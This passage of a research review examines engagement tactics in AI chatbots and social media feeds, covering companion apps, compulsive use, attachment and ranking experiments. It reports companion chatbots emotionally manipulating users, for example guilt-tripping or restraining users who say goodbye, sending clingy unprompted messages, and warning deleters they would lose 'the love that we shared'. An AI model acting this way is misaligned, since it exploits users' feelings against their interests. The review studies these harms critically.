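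### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The researchers asked participants how they had felt when they read the reply, and checked which feelings were associated with staying longer. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger was associated with more messages and more words after every manipulative reply, but not with more time, which suggests that angry participants sent quick retorts. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the extra engagement. Participants rated their feelings after the conversation ended, so the links between feelings and engagement are less certain than the effect of the replies.

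The team also read 250 conversations in which people had written back, all of which a company's dashboard would record as engagement. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, including one who offered to return "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Of those who received the arm-grabbing reply, a third objected, with messages such as "Are you threatening me?"

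A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral one after 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after both, and raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The most effective tactic therefore doesn't seem to need users to feel attached, and might work just as well in an assistant with no personality.

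Guilt may matter more to people who have used a companion for months. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but said its farewell "made me second-guess everything". Experiments in which people use a companion for only five minutes could not detect this effect of long-term use.

### The cost to the company

In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a fictional company's chatbot replied to a user's goodbye. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after physical restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. Their intention to warn others followed the same pattern, rising from 35 after a neutral reply to 67 after physical restraint. They were also more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued after restraint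 (37) and neglect (31) than after a neutral reply (17).

The "one more thing" reply did not significantly worsen any of these measures. De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation of this kind. In his own data, however, users did rate the reply as more manipulative than a neutral one, though they did not hold it against the company. According to the 2026 summary, curiosity has less effect on people who perceive an intention to manipulate them.

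People gave these ratings for an imaginary app, and those who said they would quit might not. But if the ratings are roughly accurate, a company that tracked both engagement and cancellations would drop the arm-grabbing message and keep the teaser.

The audit gives little sign that companies had already done this. The most effective tactic appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies, while the two least effective were the most common. Chai, whose maker had published a method for rewarding chatbots when users write back, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used these tactics. The models may simply have been imitating clingy partners in romantic fiction. The study does not establish whether training, the developers' instructions or something else produced the replies.

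### Follow-up offers and teasers

Most conversations end without a goodbye, and general-purpose assistants use milder ways to prolong them. Hiniker and colleagues describe a "validate-inform-extend loop" in ChatGPT and Claude. The chatbot praises the question, answers it and then offers something else, such as more ways to cook potatoes or a visual summary of its answer. Companion chatbots ask more personal questions. When a young man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, it asked whether he felt "a soft warmth, or just relief".

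The supposed mechanism is social habit, since people consider it rude to ignore a question. Teasers also arouse curiosity by withholding something. The experiments on farewells come close to measuring the effect of teasers, because "I want to say one more thing" is a teaser. They are weaker evidence about ordinary offers, which withhold nothing. The 85 complete ChatGPT histories could show how often people accept such offers, but the paper gives no figure.

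### Daily rewards and streaks

Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts the reward on its subscription page, so that anyone collecting it also sees the prices. All three apps also assign levels to the user's "relationship" with a character. Paradot awards points towards the next level, and higher levels can unlock more "intimacy".

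Rauh and colleagues connect these features to "playing by appointment", a dark pattern from video games in which players have to follow a schedule set by the product. A streak, which counts consecutive days and returns to zero after a missed one, adds the fear of losing accumulated progress. A plain daily reward is gentler because a player who misses a day loses only that day's reward.

The audit recorded these designs but didn't measure whether they bring people back. A company could test this by switching off the rewards for a random group of users. If those users visited less often and didn't miss the extra visits, they had probably been coming for the rewards.

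### Notifications and messages sent first

Linky sent researchers dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off required changing at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also give users in-app currency for switching notifications on. Other apps send messages that sound more like a partner's. One woman was visiting her real boyfriend when her Character.AI companion sent "Hey, where are you?" and "I could be better".

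A notification reminds people that the app exists, and one from a character also seems to call for an answer. In a rare measurement of how people respond, users of the AI character Lita answered within an hour 22.4% of the messages it sent unprompted, compared with 72.6% of its ordinary replies.

The gap is unsurprising because an ordinary reply reaches someone who is already in the conversation. Still, the lower figure means that more than one unprompted message in five got a quick answer. Some of those users might have written to Lita that hour anyway, and without a comparison group that received no such messages, we don't know how much extra use the messages caused. Her users also worked with the people who built her, and a second check held back doubtful messages. An app that sends dozens of messages a day would probably get a much smaller share of answers but could still start more conversations.

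### Unpredictable replies

People who call chatbots addictive often compare them to slot machines, which pay out at irregular intervals. Hiniker and colleagues write that social media companies raised engagement by holding back "likes" and releasing them in batches, and predict that chatbots will learn to ration affection in the same way. They give no example of a chatbot that does this.

Some companion apps contain games of chance. Linky has slot machine games and "gacha" games, named after Japanese toy vending machines, in which users spend in-app currency to draw cards of varying rarity. These games are separate from the conversation, so any effect they have on users is weak evidence about the effect of the chatbot's replies.

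Chatbot replies vary because the software normally picks words with some randomness, so variation alone is not evidence of a reward scheme. A proper test would randomly assign users to receive more or less variable replies of the same average quality, then compare how often each group returned.

### Paywalls in mid-conversation

A paywall can appear when a user most wants to continue. Paradot told the researchers that it was creating memories of their chats, but showed them an offer to upgrade when they clicked to see the memories. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman whose companion blocked her when they argued. The messages she needed to win him back soon used up her free allowance, "and then you have to pay for more."

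Users would pay because they want to finish something, or to repair a quarrel, at the point where stopping feels worst. Her account shows that a quarrel can lead to a payment, but not that the app started the quarrel for that purpose. Neither study measured how many people pay at such moments. The companies presumably know, since they record the time of every payment.

Unlike the other devices, a paywall reduces engagement for everyone who declines to pay. For a user who wants to stop but keeps chatting, running out of free messages may be the app's most effective interruption.

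## Evidence on compulsive use and emotional dependence

The most effective teaser in the farewell experiments kept people in a conversation for about 80 extra seconds. Addiction would be far more serious, with people returning for months, failing to cut down and neglecting the rest of their lives. Users' own accounts suggest that some people struggle with chatbots in this way. Experiments have shown that a chatbot's personality can make people more attached to it, but not that any single feature makes people lose control of their use.

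### The criteria for behavioural addiction

A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity, such as gambling, rather than to a substance. The psychologist Mark Griffiths divided it into six components. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen and colleagues collected Reddit posts and comments by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots. Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms.

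| Component | Meaning | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour | 55% |
| Conflict | It interferes with other parts of life | 32% |
| Relapse | Attempts to cut down fail | 23% |
| Withdrawal | Stopping brings on bad feelings | 19% |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | 14% |
| Tolerance | The person needs more and more of it for the same effect | Not among the symptoms listed |

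In ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, people with gaming disorder lose control over their gaming, give it growing priority over other interests and daily activities, and carry on despite the harm. The pattern normally has to last 12 months for a diagnosis. Addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use.

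Chatbot users have reported five of Griffiths' six components, and some of their posts fit the three features of gaming disorder. But no clinician assessed these users, and a single post can't show that a problem lasted a year.

### What users who feel addicted describe

Shen and colleagues searched 14 Reddit forums for terms such as "addiction" and ended up with 334 posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. They attribute the appeal of chatbots to what they call the "AI Genie", the ability to get exactly what one wants with almost no effort.

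In the largest group, with 125 cases, users had become absorbed in roleplay, meaning interactive stories with fictional characters. One of these users spent whole days on stories and fell behind with schoolwork. Another 86 had become attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist, and 13 could not stop asking questions. The researchers assigned no type to the other 110.

Users blamed different features depending on what they did with the chatbot. Roleplayers mentioned being able to customise characters and plots (22 cases) and to run many chats at once (6). People attached to a companion mentioned its constant agreement (13) and emotional manipulation (11). Their examples included a Character.AI message warning people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

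That message is easy to condemn and remove. Customisation is harder to condemn or remove, because it is also why many people enjoy these apps without trouble, and a company would hardly have a product without it.

When users tried to stop, simply cutting down or deleting the app helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Replacing the chatbot with writing, drawing, gaming or another hobby helped roleplayers in 18 of 19 cases. Making friends helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three roleplayers who did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that many roleplayers wanted the stories more than they wanted the chatbot.

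Posts like these can reveal harms that a company's usage figures would miss, and suggest which features to test. Like the press reports of delusions, they can't show how common the problem is or separate the chatbot's effect from the user's earlier troubles. In 22 cases people mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, or fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life. Some had done this for years, though one said Character.AI had made it far more intense.

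HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that researchers found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in those of comparison groups. The comparison makes this kind of evidence somewhat stronger, but the distress may have come before the Replika use. The team also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to the companions during a period of loneliness or grief.

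### The epistemic rabbit hole

The 13 people who could not stop asking questions are the most relevant to the link between engagement and information. Shen and colleagues call their problem an "epistemic rabbit hole". These people ask one open-ended question after another, often telling themselves that they are being productive, until their work or wellbeing suffers. The answers themselves keep them going, without any need for attachment to a character.

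One user described brain fog and the loss of their inner monologue, which years of gaming and web surfing had never caused. They found AI search more addictive than ordinary browsing because the supply of new answers never ran out, and they had trouble staying away from it. The researchers' table lists no relapses in this group, although this case looks like one. Of the nine people in the group who reported symptoms, six said their use conflicted with other parts of their lives and three reported changes in their thinking.

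This type is the hardest to tell apart from ordinary satisfaction. Another user felt anxious at the thought of going back to Google because blog posts take so long to get to the point, a complaint that many people without a problem would share. Failed attempts to stop and neglected work are better signs of compulsion than a strong preference for quick answers.

Some assistants add teasers to their answers, which might deepen a rabbit hole by supplying the next question. Users in Shen and colleagues' study instead blamed the speed of the answers, though only two did so. Thirteen cases are too few to show which features matter.

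### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, report a four-week trial that tested the effects of interaction mode and conversation topic. They gave 981 people ChatGPT accounts to use for at least five minutes a day. Some could only type, while others could also talk to a voice with either a neutral or a more engaging personality. Within each group, the researchers assigned some people personal topics, some practical topics and some no topic.

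At the end of the study, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of either the voice or the topic on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. This is some evidence against the idea that a warmer voice quickly makes people dependent, but it is not strong, because each combination of voice and topic had only about 109 people and most of them used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes.

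Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four measures, whichever version they had. This is the trial's best-known finding, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.22 between time spent with the chatbot and the change in how much people socialised, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between participants in that change. People who had socialised less before the trial also used the chatbot slightly more during it, and a bad month could lead someone both to socialise less and to use the chatbot more.

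Phang and colleagues also summarise an earlier analysis, in which people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, once the researchers adjusted for time spent. But the voice versions led people to spend more time with the chatbot, so someone who typed for ten minutes a day may have been a keener user than someone who talked for ten minutes. Adjusting for time therefore brings back differences between people that random assignment had removed. The later abstract reports no significant effects, and there is little reason to believe that a voice protects users from loneliness or dependence.

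On average, participants became less lonely during the four weeks but also socialised less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the routine of a daily task could explain both changes. Of the 2,539 people who joined, 61% did not finish.

Fang and colleagues also found that participants with more trust in the chatbot at the end of the study tended to be more dependent on it and to report more problematic use. This is a correlation, so trust may encourage people to rely on a chatbot, or relying on it may lead them to trust it.

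### ChatGPT's heaviest users

Phang, the lead author, worked at OpenAI, and the team also had access to the company's usage records, which outside researchers lack. They used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They paid particular attention to about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

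Even in this group, most people almost never triggered the software. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, emotional use stayed level or fell for most people but rose for a small number.

OpenAI's records did not contain enough about users' lives to establish the cause of that rise. A user whose conversations become more affectionate may be responding to the chatbot's manner or to a change in their own life, such as a divorce. The researchers also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, though the heaviest users were slightly more likely to.

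### An experiment that varied how far an AI seeks a relationship

The best evidence on a particular design choice comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. The team used one to produce five versions of the same Llama model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.

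They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of these versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people given a relationship-seeking version with those given a relationship-avoiding one. Except for the last two rows, the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
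| Finding it engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (margin of error −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People became somewhat more attached to the warmer chatbot, although they found it no more helpful and it had no measurable effect on their health. The comparison probably overstates the effect of making an ordinary assistant warmer, because the other chatbot was unusually cold.

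The appeal of relationship-seeking versions also faded. Their lead on engagement fell from 11 points to 4, yet participants' sadness at parting grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" that outlasts "liking", a pattern psychologists associate with addiction. They found it in 23% of participants, and estimate that one more person develops it for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

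The 23% are not addicts. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell, so even a mild change could apparently put someone in this group. Sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people often feel a little sad when something ends. Tolerance involves both fading enjoyment and needing more, but the experiment fixed the number of sessions, so it could not show whether participants would have needed more of them.

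Participants became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking version of the model, and less attached to the most extreme version. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less relationship-seeking than the version that produced the most attachment, so a company aiming for attachment would want only a small increase. Memory of past chats, which critics often say keeps users coming back, mostly made no difference, although participants clearly noticed it.

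The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People assigned to discuss personal matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than people who discussed politics, and their emotional health ended up slightly worse (0.06 standard deviations).

### Trials that add or remove chatbots

Other researchers have tested chatbot use as a whole by asking some people to start or stop. In a 2026 trial with 12,365 French adults, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked one group to have a personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days. These people became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than people who carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that they also ate more meals alone, even though they rated the conversations as pleasant. In a trial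 this large, even very small changes can be statistically significant, so the direction of these results is more informative than their significance.

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for a single day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. The two-week group ended up less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time.

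The two-week group also met more people face to face, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. A chatbot may therefore make people slightly lonelier just by being useful, even without manipulative features. The group's mood and general wellbeing did not improve significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, their problematic use was 0.12 standard deviations lower than the other group's, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

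More than 80% of those who finished the two-week break kept to it completely, which suggests that most regular users can stop if someone pays them $80. But Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone with a serious dependence would probably have refused.

Smaller trials have found little sign that companions are unusually habit-forming. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to ten minutes a day with either a companion chatbot or word games. After three weeks the groups did not differ in loneliness or in their relationships, though the trial was too small to detect an effect like the one Zhao and colleagues found. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.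 UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that, after a two-week experiment, students who had texted a chatbot were less likely to continue than those who had texted another student.

These participants had not chosen to use a companion, and a person who downloads Replika after a bereavement may react differently. Studies of people who did choose one last longer but lack random assignment. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in which lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did tended to become lonelier later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Only 37% of its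 original participants answered the second survey.

### The dispute over "AI addiction"

Critics of the term argue that it treats heavy but ordinary use as an illness. In Shen and colleagues' summary, these critics say that any diagnosis should require evidence that chatbot use damages people's lives or stops them from functioning, and that researchers have too little of it.

The critics also have good reason to distrust the questionnaires. Researchers have adapted many of them from scales for addiction to social media, smartphones or the internet, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. Others are new but cover the same symptoms, such as craving and withdrawal, and may not distinguish emotional from practical dependence. An accountant who checks every spreadsheet with an assistant might truthfully say that she uses it more than last year, thinks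 about it often and would be anxious without it, just as she might say of her email.

High scores on these scales tend to go with procrastination, fatigue and poorer wellbeing. But according to *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, surveys taken at a single moment can't establish which came first. Students may, for example, turn to ChatGPT because they are already tired or late with an essay.

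Shen and colleagues reply that some people are harmed. Sixty-three of their cases described conflict with the rest of life, the kind of impairment the critics ask to see, and they argue that refusing to name a problem may leave people without help. They add that researchers still argue about gaming disorder but agree that the harms deserve investigation. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, go further and propose treating intense chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, partly because it may interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, is more cautious and reviews the problem without presenting it as an established diagnosis.

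As critics argue, a high score on a borrowed scale doesn't show that someone is ill. The Reddit posts show that some people want to stop and struggle to, but not that they share a distinct disorder. Better questionnaires would ask about failed attempts to stop and neglected duties, and researchers should check the answers against other records, because the two can differ. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial, the group assigned to two weeks reported using AI much less than the other group did, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

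### What each kind of study can prove about a feature

If a company wanted to know whether a login streak makes people use its companion app compulsively, the usual kinds of study would answer different parts of the question.

| Kind of study | What it could establish about the streak | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by people who feel addicted | Some users blame it, and how they say it affects them | Whether they are right, and how many others are affected |
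| A single survey | Whether people with long streaks report more problems | Which came first |
| Surveys a year apart | Whether long streaks come before new problems | Whether something else caused both |
| The company's usage records | Whose use rises, and when | Why it rises, and what happens outside the app |
| A trial of using the app or not | Whether the app as a whole affects people | Whether the streak is responsible |
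| A trial of the app with and without the streak | The streak's average effect | Rare or slow harms |

The last design is the strongest, and Kirk and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both used it to study a chatbot's manner. Nobody seems to have published such a trial of streaks, teasers, notifications or paywalls with compulsive use as the outcome. The farewell experiments isolated single replies, but tracked their effects for minutes rather than months.

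Even a good trial can miss a serious harm to a few people. If a feature made one user in 1,000 worse by a standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would move by 0.001 standard deviations. The margin of error on emotional health in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues was 50 times as large. Among ChatGPT's billion weekly users, one in 1,000 would be a million people. Only a company can run trials big enough to find an effect like this, and it would have to measure problematic use as well as engagement.

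### How many people are affected

There is no reliable figure for how many people use chatbots compulsively. The Reddit posts don't show what share of users are affected, most of the trials recruited people who were not looking for a companion, and the scales measure different things.

The best available numbers measure how many people use AI for company at all. In Kirk and colleagues' sample of British adults, selected to match the census, 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional comfort at least once in the previous year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, so counting only companion app users would miss them.

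The 4% is a rough guide to how many people might be at risk of emotional dependence, and most of them may be content. It leaves out people stuck in an epistemic rabbit hole and may leave out many of the roleplayers, who made up the largest group on Reddit.

Heavy use doesn't necessarily last, either. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots altogether.

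## What social media experiments show about engagement ranking

Social media companies were ranking posts by predicted engagement long before anyone trained a chatbot for it, and researchers have run large experiments on its effects. These experiments measure things that chatbot studies have hardly examined, such as how much of their own use people would rather avoid and whether a feed tuned for engagement changes their politics. They can't show how chatbots affect their users.

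### A model of impulsive and considered preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that platforms are mistaken when they treat a long session as proof of a good one. Similarly, a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. Their model assumes a company that only wants its users to be happy, so the result does not depend on greed.

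The model divides each user into two selves. The considered self decides whether to open the app, and benefits from each item until it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to what is on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. The considered self can leave only after an item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

On average, a user who opens the app gets:

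$$\text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

*v* is the value of an item while the considered self is still interested, and *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, *q* is the chance that the considered self still wants another, and *p* is the chance that the item makes the impulsive self continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the extra ones, which bring no benefit and take up time worth *W* each.

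In this example, a woman opens a video app wanting to watch ten videos on average (*q* = 0.9). Each video is worth 1.5 points to her, and the time it takes to watch would be worth 1 point elsewhere. The table shows what happens as the company makes the videos harder to stop watching without making them better.

| Chance that a video hooks her (*p*) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
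| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A user's viewing peaks at the point where the app has become worthless to her. Beyond that point, opening it would leave her worse off, so she quits, and the company loses its most active user without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes. If more moreish videos are also better, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge.

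The company could also have got her to watch 14 videos without a hook, by holding her interest for longer. Her net benefit would then be 7 instead of 1, but the session length would be the same.

Return visits are a better guide, since the considered self decides whether to open the app. In the model, though, the user opens it whenever she expects any benefit, so retention doesn't fall until almost all the benefit has gone. Companies also find retention hard to train on, because people return late and for many reasons. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest gets round this by rewarding earlier behaviour that predicts a return, such as saving a post or following a long trail of related ones. Pinterest also penalises posts that people open and leave within a second.

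This is probably an improvement on counting clicks, because saving a recipe seems more deliberate than tapping on one. But every signal in the system still measures use. Wang and colleagues found that people came back sooner after longer sessions, with a median difference of about 2.2 hours for sessions over five minutes. Keen users may simply have longer sessions and return sooner, and the team acknowledges that the evidence is observational.

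### How much social media use people would rather avoid

Kleinberg and colleagues' model does not include habit, so today's session does not make tomorrow's more tempting. Habit is central to *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), which defines addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem, meaning that people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

In 2020, economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. An app recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the economists paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the next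 three weeks.

To measure self-control, the researchers let another random group set optional daily time limits that, in most cases, users could not override immediately. 78% set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept them into the final weeks, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This suggests they expected to give in to temptation without it, since people seldom pay to restrict themselves otherwise.

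The study's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits directly cut use by 22 minutes a day. The other 26 minutes come from an economic model in which each day of lower use weakens the habit and lowers use the next day. The calculation makes the cautious assumption that the limits removed self-control problems completely, but it also depends on assumptions about how habits fade. Most of the alternatives the economists tried gave larger effects.

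Individual results varied widely around the average. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also warn against treating overuse as proof that a product does harm overall. They value the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the benefits of individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The group paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better rather than because they were happier.

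The 31% doesn't measure the share of use that engagement-optimised design causes. The experiment changed people's incentives and tools but left the apps alone, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications, friends' messages or boredom. The use it measured also included web browsing. The pandemic had just begun, and the participants chose to join, although the estimate rose when the economists reweighted the sample to resemble the country's population.

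In the chatbot trial closest to the social media experiments, Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI assistants for two weeks. The trial did not settle the question of habit, because participants' own reports of how much they used AI afterwards did not match their ChatGPT records.

### What ranking changes in the feed

Researchers usually compare an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the top ten tweets each user would have seen in each feed. The users then judged the tweets in random order.

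Tweets selected by Twitter's engagement ranking came across as angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users slightly preferred the ranked selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological one for political tweets, by 0.18.

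Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and partisanship, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had picked, so a platform with millions of tweets might do better.

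Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the standard ranked one around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. In this experiment, the standard ranking seemed to reduce people's exposure to untrustworthy sources.

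Meta took part in the research, but it could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor the findings. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, sets out these terms in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*.

The dispute is about changes Meta made to the ordinary feed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud, which Guess and colleagues did not report. For part of the experiment, the control group's feed therefore limited misinformation more than usual. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy news fell by around 24% as a share of all news views in this period.

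Guess and colleagues found that this share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the two figures were directly comparable, undoing the 24% drop would leave the ranked feed about 22% lower, so the emergency changes would explain roughly half of the ranked feed's advantage. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the changes did not cover the whole experiment. The criticism does establish that the study tested Facebook's ranking in an emergency, which may not resemble its ranking in an ordinary month.

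Researchers ran the largest recent experiment on X (formerly Twitter) without needing the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), they assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed.

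| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found in a simulation that, without algorithmic curation, people engaged less but spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed.

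Engagement may not be the only reason for the political tilt. Gauthier and colleagues note that effects like these depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and Elon Musk had bought Twitter the year before. But they also cite earlier research finding that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

### Effects on political views and feelings

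Guess and colleagues found that a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. For some time, many people took this as evidence that ranking has little political influence.

Gauthier and colleagues found a similar result when they switched the algorithm off. About a quarter of their participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, so they could also measure the effect of switching it on. Those switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, 25.2% found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about each party's supporters.

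The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off therefore doesn't restore people's original feeds. If the same thing happens on Facebook, the 2020 experiment could not have detected it, because its participants had already spent years building their lists of friends and pages with the algorithm's help.

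Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed are unusual, and only they could have the algorithm switched on. They were slightly older and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample for these differences did not remove the effect, but it could not correct for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control. The group was also fairly small, at 1,206 people, and the plausible range for the 0.12 shift is 0.04 to 0.21.

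Another kind of experiment leaves the platform's algorithm running and reorders its output. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that used a language model to check political posts for hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar traits. For a week in summer 2024, the extension moved posts with these traits far down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

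People who saw less hostility felt warmer towards the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by 2.5. The team compares these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The group that saw less hostility also felt less angry and sad while reading, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

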